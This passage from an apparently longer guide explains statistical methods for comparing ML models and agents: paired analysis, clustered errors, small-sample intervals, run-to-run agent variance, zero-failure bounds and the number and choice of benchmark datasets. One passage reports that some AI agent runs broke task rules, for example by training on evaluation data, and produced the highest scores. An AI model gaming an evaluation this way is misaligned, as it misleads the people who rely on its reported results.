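$$\mathrm{Var}[A-B] = \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B]$$

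The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. An unpaired analysis leaves it out, as if the models had answered different sets of questions.

Suppose a second model has the same chance of success as the first on each of the 500 invented questions, so any lead is due to luck. In an unpaired analysis, the standard error of the lead is 2.9 points. Pairing removes the question noise and leaves 2.0 points of answer noise. Averaging ten answers per question reduces that to 0.6 points. Without pairing, averaging helps little because the question noise remains.

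Wang gives similar figures for typical pairs of language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows how large a lead must be to be significant at the 5% level.

| Analysis | Invented test, 500 questions | HumanEval, 164 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 5.7 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4.3 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 3.9 points | 8 points |
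| Paired, answers averaged | 1.2 points | 2–4 points |

Only the last row would let anybody take a two-point lead seriously, and on HumanEval even that is doubtful.

Wang repeated such measurements on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score. This rule of thumb lets a reader who sees a model score 70% on 500 questions guess that a lead must be about 4 points to stand out from noise, even if the paper has no error bars. In paired comparisons, answer noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half that from answers. This pattern did not hold at low temperatures, and the rule of thumb failed on multiple-choice tests where models scored little better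 than guessing. Wang also left out the effect of related questions, so the rule probably gives too small a margin for tests that contain them.

When each model answers once, the whole comparison comes down to the questions that exactly one of them gets right. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends McNemar's test for this case. If A alone is right on 55 questions and B alone on 45, A leads by 10 questions, or 2 points out of 500. The test statistic is

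$$z = \frac{55-45}{\sqrt{55+45}} = 1.0$$

which is well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. If the models had disagreed on only 20 questions, 15 to 5, the lead would still be 2 points, but $z$ would be 2.2. The two headline scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

Pairing works only if both models face the same task. Jarmak found that one of the monograph's own experiment designs would have given one system a modified copy of a code repository and the other the original, under the same task name.

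Comparing many models also raises the risk of reporting a difference that is due to chance, because each pair of models is another opportunity to find one, and six models make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models by treating models as a fixed factor and questions as a random one. It applies this method to six models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. It concludes that claims about how models rank hold up only if the analysis both pairs the questions and corrects for the number of comparisons.

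Averaging many answers can also make a trivial difference statistically significant, and even a precise average may be the wrong thing to measure. Wang imagines two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of being right on every true/false question. Enough answers would confirm the one-point lead, but if each model could answer many times and submit its most common answer, both would score 100%. The less useful model can even have the higher average. If model A has a 10% chance of being right on every question, while model B is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest, B's average is five times as high. But someone who can reliably check answers, as with formal proofs, can retry A until it solves every question.

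### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent of one another. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends a corrected standard error for such clusters, which on a large test amounts to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

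Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster and then squares each sum, so the result is larger when scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. If all questions about a passage always get the same score, each passage counts as a single observation.

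The correction can be large. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 without the correction and 1.34 with it. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this roughly threefold increase means the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%.

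Miller also combines clustering and pairing in an example with two fictional models. The first leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Only the 2.5-point lead is statistically significant, although it is the smallest difference, because HumanEval has few questions and those in MGSM are translations of one another. A reader who only counted wins would choose the second model.

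### Why small tests need different intervals

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised benchmarks have too few questions for this. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers, had the same problem.

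They call the failure "fairly catastrophic", which is fair for very small tests and for scores near 0% or 100% but seems harsh for 92.5%. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the model never makes a mistake.

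Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method goes through the possible true accuracies, calculates the standard error each would imply, and keeps the accuracies compatible with the observed score. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it gives 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20, 84% to 100%. For 350 out of 500, it differs from the usual interval by less than 0.2 points at either end. When questions were related, they found that the usual interval was still unreliable on small tests, even with Miller's correction.

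Models that each complete only a few tasks are hard to rank reliably. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do office work in real business software. It gave models up to 106 tasks, most of which took over 100 steps. The best model tested, which newer ones have since replaced, fully completed four tasks (3.8%), and several others completed two. The Wilson intervals are about 1.5% to 9.3% for four tasks and 0.5% to 6.6% for two, so the order of these models on full completion is close to arbitrary. A second score gives partial credit and uses more information, but the top three models were within 0.7 points of each other on it. When four of the models tried each task three times and only the best attempt counted, the partial-credit score rose by about 8 points.

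### Repeated runs of AI agents

Chance can affect an agent's result at more points, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and each step depends on what happened before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check the agent's repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

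The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the agents repeatable, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still caused small differences. It also cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds.

Small differences between runs grew quickly. In two runs at temperature zero, the same agent wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run then wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The run that wrote "Let me search" looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

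Bjarnason and colleagues use the same formula as for training seeds to calculate how many runs are needed at the median standard deviation. Detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Many papers report gains of this size from one run.

Even 36 runs would establish only which agent is better on these 500 problems. One of the agents averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total standard error for a single run at that score is 2.1 points, so by the law of total variance, the choice of problems contributes a standard error of about 1.5 points. More runs can't reduce that error when estimating the agent's success rate on software problems in general. A paired comparison of two agents would remove some of it.

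An average also doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same problem. The same agent solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The first figure matters to users who can check the results and try again, while the second matters to users who need the agent to work every time.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (September 2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, took the opposite approach and studied one task in depth. They ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each. In each run, the agent had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the probability that the resulting program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. With so many flights, the scoring noise was only about 0.0005, so nearly all the variation in scores came from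 the agents' work.

The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six averages. When two agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Separating the agents on a given model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, since the widest gaps were chosen after the results were known.

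The experiment still detected a real difference. Switching three of the pairings to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, seven times its standard error. But with one run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

A few runs are much more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Keeping the best of three attempts improved the typical result by 0.0081, almost as much as using the larger model did. Before choosing the best attempt, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had to reject those that broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, but they included the seven highest scores.

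Jarmak describes a smaller case from CodeProbe, a tool that turns past code changes into test tasks. In a single run on a group of five tasks, one configuration led the baseline by an average of 0.054. Its lead on one task was 0.300, which added 0.060 to the average, more than the entire difference. After three new runs of each configuration, the lead on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. The original result came from one unusually low baseline score.

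### When a test finds no failures

Safety testers often want to report that a model does not do something, such as reveal a password or help with a dangerous request. If they run $n$ independent trials and see no failures, the usual interval has zero width and is useless. A better bound comes from asking how high the failure rate $p$ could be before a clean result became surprising. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives

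$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is therefore 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, and a model that failed 0.5% of the time would pass 22% of the time. In a million uses, a rate of 1% means 10,000 failures. To push the bound down to one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials.

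The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model lacks an ability. Two of the models tested on SaaS-Bench completed none of the 106 tasks, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.8%. It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. As Wang remarks, nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem.

The bound is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 prompts with ten answers each, and each prompt either always causes a failure or never does. The testers then have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 10%. Rewording each prompt ten times creates the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

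The $3/n$ bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound on the true rate rises to $3/(0.8n)$, or from 1% to 1.25% for 300 trials. When the grader is itself a language model, testers also have to estimate the percentage of failures it catches, usually from a sample that people have checked.

Finally, $p$ is the failure rate for the kind of trial that the testers ran. If they used 300 ordinary requests in English, the 1% bound applies only to requests like those. It doesn't cover how often the model fails in another language, after a long conversation, or when someone is trying to make it fail. More trials of the original kind would lower the bound for ordinary English requests but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about these other cases.

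## The number and choice of datasets

Adding questions to a test set makes the score more precise for questions of that kind. But the claim that a method "improves reasoning" also covers existing and future datasets built from other sources, and the method's lead may vary across them. For such a claim, each dataset is a single observation, regardless of how many questions it contains or how many models researchers trained on it.

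*Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) compares the datasets in a benchmark study with the patients in a clinical trial. Measuring one patient's blood pressure a hundred times gives a very accurate figure for that patient but poor evidence that a drug works for other people. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) likewise treats the number of datasets as the sample size, which can be as small as five and is usually well below 30.

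*Time for a change* (2016) describes the usual analysis. Researchers average the difference between two methods over all runs on each dataset, which leaves one number per dataset, and then run a statistical test on those numbers.

### The interval over three datasets

In the invented paper, method A's leads over baseline B on the three datasets are +5, +2 and −1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is

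$$SE = \frac{3}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.73$$

With only three observations, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 4.30, and the 95% interval is 2 ± 7.5, or about −5.5 to +9.5. A's average lead across all datasets of this type could be more than nine points, or B could be five points better. More seeds would measure the lead on each dataset more precisely, but wouldn't remove the differences between datasets.

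The researchers could easily get a more favorable result by counting runs instead of datasets. They trained three pairs of models on each dataset, which gives nine differences. Suppose the seeds had no effect, so that each lead appears three times in the list. The standard deviation is then 2.6 and the standard error is 0.87. The interval runs from just above 0 to just below 4, so repeating the same three numbers has made the result statistically significant.

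The number of datasets needed to detect an average lead of $\delta$ with 80% power is roughly

$$D = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the lead across datasets. The formula has no factor of 2, unlike the one for training runs, because each dataset supplies a difference and not two separate scores. For a lead of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3, it gives 18 datasets, or about 20 after a correction for small samples.

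Boulesteix and colleagues did this calculation for methods that classify patients by the activity of their genes. In that field, the difference in error rate between two methods commonly has a standard deviation of 7 points across datasets, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 43 datasets. Most of the comparison papers they reviewed used between 2 and 11. With ten datasets and the same standard deviation, the true difference would have to be about 7 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

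Later researchers have treated the figure of 43 as a general standard. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* justifies its 49 datasets partly by pointing out that they exceed the recommended minimum of 43. But that minimum depends on a 3-point difference and a 7-point spread in error rates for gene data. The survival study used other measures on other kinds of data, so it may have needed far fewer datasets or far more.

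Most papers fall far short of both numbers. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* cites a finding that only 6% of the empirical results published at NeurIPS, and 8% of those at ICLR, another leading conference, use more than ten datasets. That benchmark had 13 prediction tasks, but only four with very large samples, which it gives as the reason the differences at that size were not significant.

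### Tests over datasets

The t interval gives a point of accuracy the same weight everywhere, and Demšar doubts that this makes sense. Going from 96% to 98% accuracy halves the errors, while going from 60% to 62% removes one error in twenty, yet both count as a gain of two points. The interval also requires that the leads follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with a handful of datasets. In addition, one extreme result can dominate the average.

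Demšar therefore recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. The researcher ranks the differences between the methods' scores on each dataset from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. The test uses only these ranks and discards the exact size of the differences. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

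Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version has a fixed setting for the smallest allowed branch, and the other tunes it. The tuned version did better on ten datasets, worse on two, and tied on two. The ranks of its wins add up to 93 and those of its losses to 12, with the ranks of the ties split between the two sums. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so Demšar concludes that the tuning helped.

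The sign test is simpler still and only counts wins. If two methods are equally good, the result on each dataset is like a coin toss, and the chance that one of them wins on all $D$ datasets is $2 \times 0.5^D$. Five wins out of five give p = 0.0625, and six out of six give p = 0.031, so a significant result at the 0.05 level requires at least six datasets. The Wilcoxon test has the same minimum, since its most extreme outcome also occurs when one method wins on every dataset. With three datasets, neither test can give a p-value below 0.25.

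Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test is slightly too lenient. It lists five wins out of five, seven out of eight and eleven out of fourteen as significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-values are 0.0625, 0.070 and 0.057. The entries match a normal approximation that is inaccurate for such small numbers. In the C4.5 example, Demšar counts one of the two ties as a win for each side, which makes eleven wins out of fourteen. Leaving the ties out makes ten out of twelve, with an exact p-value of 0.039. So whether the sign test result is significant depends on how the researcher handles the two ties, while the Wilcoxon result is comfortably significant.

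Some researchers count only the wins that are statistically significant on their own dataset. Demšar objects that, in an extreme case, A could beat B on 1,000 datasets out of 1,000, each time by too little to be significant. The count of significant wins would then be zero, though nobody would believe that A won every time by luck.

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. If it finds a difference somewhere, a follow-up test shows which methods differ. In the Nemenyi version, two of $k$ methods differ significantly if their average ranks over $D$ datasets are further apart than

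$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6D}}$$

where $q$ comes from a table and grows with the number of methods. Demšar compared four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets. The Friedman test was significant, but the critical difference was 2.569 × √(20/84) = 1.25, and the best and worst average ranks, 1.96 and 3.14, were only 1.18 apart. The conclusion was that some of the four versions differed, but 14 datasets were too few for this test to identify them.

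Another drawback of average ranks is that the difference between A and B depends on which other methods are compared. Adding methods that score between A and B on a dataset moves their ranks further apart, even though their scores stay the same. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) gives an example with seven classifiers and 54 datasets, in which whether the difference between the same two classifiers was significant depended on which of the others were included. A researcher can avoid this by running a Wilcoxon test on A and B alone and correcting for the number of pairs tested.

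### What a clean sweep proves

A significant result over datasets is weaker than it sounds. The sign test can rule out that A and B win equally often, but a claim that A "usually" wins depends on how often it does. Suppose that A beats B on a share $w$ of all datasets of some type. The chance that it wins on all of $D$ randomly drawn datasets is $w^D$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% lower bound on the share:

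$$w = 0.05^{1/D}$$

This is the same reasoning that gives an upper bound on a model's failure rate after a test with no failures.

| Datasets, all won by A | Two-sided p in the sign test | Lower bound on A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 86% |
| 59 | practically 0 | 95% |

Even if A had won on all three datasets in the invented paper, it might still lose on 63% of datasets of that type. After ten straight wins, A could still lose on a quarter of datasets, even though p is 0.002. A would need 59 straight wins to support the claim that it wins at least 95% of the time. Very few papers test on that many datasets, and a single loss among the 59 would bring the supported win rate below 95%.

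### Similar datasets count for less

All of these calculations treat the datasets as independent. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) lists independence as a requirement of the Wilcoxon test. Datasets are often not independent, because they share a source, a format or a set of authors. If A suits one dataset in such a group, it will probably suit the others.

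If the leads on any two of $D$ datasets have a correlation of $\rho$, the average lead is only as precise as an average over

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{D}{1 + (D-1)\rho}$$

independent datasets. Ten datasets with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many more of the same kind the researchers add, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces ten datasets to about five. The algebra is the same as for training runs that share a data split.

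Benchmark suites contain many related datasets. VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, includes one task of counting the objects in computer-generated scenes and another of judging their distance. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, point out that both tasks use the same images, so those images count twice in the average. They also note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, for years the standard test of language models, involve comparing two or more pieces of text. A model design that is good at such comparisons could therefore win on all seven for that reason alone. In survival analysis, a recent suite of 16 financial tasks offers millions of observations, but *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* criticises it because all 16 come from one data-generating process.

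Correlated datasets can provide much less information than the same number of uncorrelated ones. *Benchmarking Differential Abundance Tests for 16S microbiome sequencing data using simulated data* is a plan for comparing 22 methods of finding which bacteria are more common in one group of samples than in another. For each simulation program, the researchers planned to make 380 artificial datasets, ten from each of 38 real ones. They calculated that the study could detect a relative difference of 0.236 between methods if the datasets were uncorrelated, but that the difference would have to be 1.6, nearly seven times as large, if the correlation was close to 1.

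Researchers can rarely measure $\rho$ when they have only a few datasets, so they must judge it by where the data came from. Three sets of school mathematics problems from different publishers are probably closely related. One set each of mathematics problems, legal questions and logic puzzles are likely to be more independent, and are better evidence for a claim about reasoning in general.

### Kernel external validity

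*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the probability that another group would get similar results if it repeated a benchmark study with different datasets of the same kind. The calculation also works for results that are not single numbers, such as a ranking of 30 methods.

Researchers first divide the conditions of the study into fixed and random factors. Datasets are typically random, while the metric and the amount of tuning may be fixed. Each dataset produces one result, such as a ranking of the methods, so a study with $n$ datasets produces $n$ results.

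Next, they decide which differences between rankings matter. A kernel is a function that takes two results and returns their similarity, here a number between 0 and 1. Matteucci and Neumann use different kernels for different research questions:

| Research question | Kernel | What makes two rankings similar |
|---|---|---|
| Does one particular method keep its place? | Borda | The method has about the same position in both |
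| Are the best methods the same? | Jaccard | The top tiers contain mostly the same methods |
| Is the whole order the same? | Mallows | Few pairs of methods swap places |

If two rankings have the same winner but the order of everything else is reversed, they are identical under a Jaccard kernel that compares only first place, but very different under the Mallows kernel. A study's external validity can therefore be high for one question and low for another.

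The kernel gives a distance between two whole studies, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the sum of the average similarities within each study, minus twice the average similarity between them. Suppose A wins on two of three datasets in one study and B wins on two of three in the other. If similarity is 1 when two datasets have the same winner and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is 5/9 within each study and 4/9 between them. The MMD is then √(5/9 + 5/9 − 8/9), or about 0.47.

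The researchers also need a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, below which two studies count as similar. They can derive it from $\delta$, a level of dissimilarity between individual results that they are willing to accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Jaccard kernel, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\delta}$, so a $\delta$ of 0.1 gives a tolerance of 0.45, and the two small studies are just too different. The kernel external validity of a study with $n$ datasets is

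$$E_n(P, \varepsilon) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{MMD}(\hat{P}_X, \hat{P}_{X'}) \le \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of results over all the datasets the researchers might draw, and $\hat{P}_X$ and $\hat{P}_{X'}$ are the results of two independent studies of the same size.

If A beats B on two thirds of all datasets, two studies with three datasets each will have similar results by this standard only 34% of the time. They have to find the same number of wins, because a difference of one win exceeds the tolerance. Each study would need roughly 16 datasets for their results to be similar 95% of the time.

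To find the necessary size without running a huge study, Matteucci and Neumann prove an approximate power law. Let $q_\alpha(n)$ be the distance that two studies of size $n$ stay within with probability $\alpha$. For large $n$,

$$\log q_\alpha(n) \approx \beta_\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\log n$$

so the distance shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets. Researchers can run a pilot study, draw many small studies from its results, measure the distances between them, and estimate $\beta_\alpha$. The required number of datasets is then $n^* = e^{2\beta_\alpha}/\varepsilon^2$, and halving the tolerance quadruples it. If $n^*$ is larger than the pilot, they add some datasets and estimate again.

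Matteucci and Neumann simulated this procedure with results from an earlier comparison of 32 encoders, which turn categories such as job titles into numbers a model can use. They kept the model, tuning and metric fixed, used the Mallows kernel, and added ten datasets at a time. After 20 datasets, they estimated that 13 were enough, and the procedure stopped. The estimate hardly changed with 30 or 40 datasets. Based on the results from all 40, a study with 13 datasets had a validity of 0.975, above the target of 0.95.

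They also analysed the encoder study as a whole, which had 48 combinations of model, tuning and metric. For a typical combination, about 15 datasets were enough to identify the same best encoders consistently, with $\delta$ at 0.1 and a probability of 95%. That is many more than the three to six in a typical machine-learning paper, but still feasible.

Their other case was a large collaborative benchmark of language models, from which they kept 45 models. They treated the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt as fixed, and the subtasks within each task as random. For some tasks the validity was close to 1 with any number of subtasks. This can happen when most models fail most subtasks, because the rankings are then full of ties and look the same every time. The results of a very hard test can therefore be reproducible without distinguishing between the models.

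High validity in this sense also doesn't mean that one method is better. If A and B each won on half of all datasets, two large studies would agree closely, and their shared finding would be that neither method usually wins. Reports of the statistic therefore need to include the finding too.

The main limit of these estimates is that they only describe what would happen if researchers drew other datasets from the pool that the original study sampled. Matteucci and Neumann say that extending them to new datasets requires a representative pool. If every dataset in the pool came from a bank, 15 might be enough to predict the results on other bank data, but they would not support a claim about hospital records. Matteucci and Neumann also tested their estimate of $n^*$ on only one artificial distribution, so it is too early to rely on it for a precise number.

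### Choosing datasets that suit a method

Using more datasets does not prevent misleading conclusions if researchers chose those datasets because of the results. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a deliberately foolish method. The archive is a collection of labelled sequences, such as heartbeats and leaf outlines, on which researchers test classification methods. The standard baseline gives each new sequence the label of the most similar known one. The foolish method does the same after removing the first quarter of every sequence.

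Dau and colleagues used real results to write a mock report in which a method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets it reported. But across all 85 datasets then in the archive, the method reduced the error by at least one percentage point on only 19, and its losses were generally larger than its wins. On one set of medical images, accuracy fell by 23 points.

For 20 wins out of 20, the sign test gives p = 0.000002, and the lower bound on the share of wins is 86%. The real share of wins was about 22%. The formulas are correct, but they assume that nobody looked at the results before choosing the datasets.

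From about 2006 to 2011, researchers had to promise informally to test on every dataset in the UCR time series archive before they got access, but some still tested on only a subset. Dau and colleagues object that readers can't tell a fair subset from a biased one when researchers don't explain their choice. They accept some reasons for using fewer datasets, such as a method that is too slow for the large ones, and they don't accuse particular researchers of cheating.

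In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 common benchmark datasets and looked for the subsets on which each method ranked best. When four datasets were chosen to favor each method, 46% of the methods could appear to be the best, and 77% could appear in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Informer, a neural network whose rank on single datasets ranged from first to last, could still come first with five well-chosen datasets.

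These percentages describe what a researcher could do by cherry-picking datasets. There are more than 700 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and a method has to come out best on only one of these sets. A researcher who picks four at random runs a smaller risk of a misleading result. Roque and colleagues also report that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, which leaves more than half of the risk.

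Dehghani and colleagues found that changing which tasks from an existing benchmark are included can change which model ranks first. They ranked 55 models by average score on every possible set of four of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. On VTAB, a different model won each of the three groups of tasks, which cover natural images, specialised images and the structure of scenes.

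Counting winners exaggerates the problem somewhat, because one model might have won on 65 of the 70 sets. Many of the 55 models were also variants of one design, and a tiny change can reorder models whose scores are close. The result is still a good reason to doubt a claim based on first place in one average. Dehghani and colleagues called their paper *The Benchmark Lottery* because a method's reputation could depend on which tasks the community happened to adopt. Researchers had little freedom to choose other tasks because reviewers asked for results on the familiar benchmarks. Every highly cited paper the team checked on improving pretrained language models had used GLUE.

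A biased choice of datasets can therefore carry over into later papers. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, a method that learns to predict a video game's next frames and practises inside its own predictions, and tested it on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each. These games became Atari 100k, the benchmark on which Agarwal and colleagues later measured the noise between seeds.

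Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that the benchmark was biased because it included only games on which either SimPLe or its main rival, Rainbow, did well. Selecting games this way does not obviously favour SimPLe over Rainbow. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for short training, Kaiser and colleagues reported that each method won on 13 of the 26 games. The selection matters more for a third method, which might do well on games where both of the others fail. It would get no credit for those games, and hundreds of hours of further testing on the 26 would not show that they were missing.

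Leaving out games on which every method plays at random has some merit, since they can't separate good methods from bad ones. But the results then support a claim only about games that some existing method can learn in two hours, which is narrower than a claim about Atari games or about learning from little data.

The choice of methods to compare against can distort results in the same way. Korkmaz found that papers on the benchmark had routinely left out the dueling architecture, a simple method from 2016, apparently because newer methods beat it after much longer training. When training was limited to two hours of play, it did better than the newer methods. DrQ, a later method built on the dueling architecture, had a reported gain of 82% over a version of Rainbow. Its lead over the dueling architecture itself was only 11%, and in another team's reimplementation it did worse.

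### Datasets are not a random sample

The tests and bounds in this section all assume that researchers drew the datasets at random from a population, but they hardly ever do. Boulesteix and colleagues, who proposed comparing datasets with patients, concede that the comparison fails on this point. Sick people usually go to a doctor, so a trial can recruit a reasonably representative group of them. But most fields keep no register of datasets, and researchers find them in repositories, in software packages, on the websites of old papers or through personal contacts.

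The contents of a repository depend on who runs it. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that theirs includes data on insects, arrowheads and stars because those subjects interested its principal investigator, and that many of its datasets come from pictures because scanners are much cheaper than brain-imaging machines. None of the datasets raises privacy issues, so whole areas of medicine and finance are likely to be underrepresented. A p-value computed from such a collection does not refer to a clearly defined population, and a sceptic could call it meaningless.

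One answer is to limit the claim to a smaller population, such as the datasets in an archive. A researcher who tests on every dataset in the archive, or on a random subset, can make an exact claim about the archive. The claim is modest, but other people can check it, and choosing datasets this way prevents cherry-picking. Extending the claim beyond the archive requires a separate argument that the archive resembles the data readers care about.

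Researchers can also write down in advance which datasets qualify. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* required each dataset to be a public table with at least two predictive variables and a record of how long each subject was followed and whether the event occurred. The study took 43 datasets from one repository and added six to cover missing areas. Readers can tell from these rules what kinds of data the results describe, though the datasets are still not a random sample.

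Researchers can avoid a shortage of datasets by simulating data. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* notes that with an unlimited supply of artificial datasets, they wouldn't need a significance test, because they would know the exact distribution of the difference between methods. However, they would know it only for data from that simulation. Boulesteix and colleagues liken simulations to animal experiments, which allow close control but can't replace trials on patients.

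The best defence of the tests is that a negative result needs fewer assumptions than a positive one. If A's lead ranges from +5 to −1 across three datasets that its inventors chose, a reader has good reason to doubt that A helps everywhere, whether or not the three are representative. An interval computed from conveniently available datasets usually understates the variation, because datasets that nobody collected would probably add to it. The 49 survival datasets may be an exception, since they range from 26 to 100,000 subjects and results may vary more among them than among the datasets that any one hospital will see. Still, the objection that the datasets are not a random sample rarely justifies a general claim when the interval includes zero, and it matters more when the interval excludes zero, because the claim then depends on whether the datasets are representative.

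Another response is to study what A's lead depends on instead of averaging over all datasets. In *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, Woods (2018) argues that a useful result should hold over a whole region of problems, data and algorithms, and that researchers should sometimes keep the algorithm constant and vary the data to find the region's edges. The survival study did this by including the size and shape of each dataset in its statistical model. Deep-learning methods improved as the number of subjects grew, but their predictions got notably worse when the data had more variables than subjects. That finding is directly useful to a doctor with 200 patients and 10,000 gene measurements per patient, who could easily choose the wrong method based on an average rank over 49 datasets.

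## Which repetition reduces which uncertainty

Researchers who can do more training runs should choose between new seeds and new datasets based on how much the variation across each contributes to the uncertainty in the result.

### Seeds and datasets in one formula

If researchers compare two methods on $D$ datasets, with $S$ seeds on each, the variance of the average lead is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dataset}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{DS}$$

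Here $\sigma^2_{\text{dataset}}$ is how much the true lead varies between datasets, and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is how much the lead varies between pairs of runs (one run of each method) on the same dataset.

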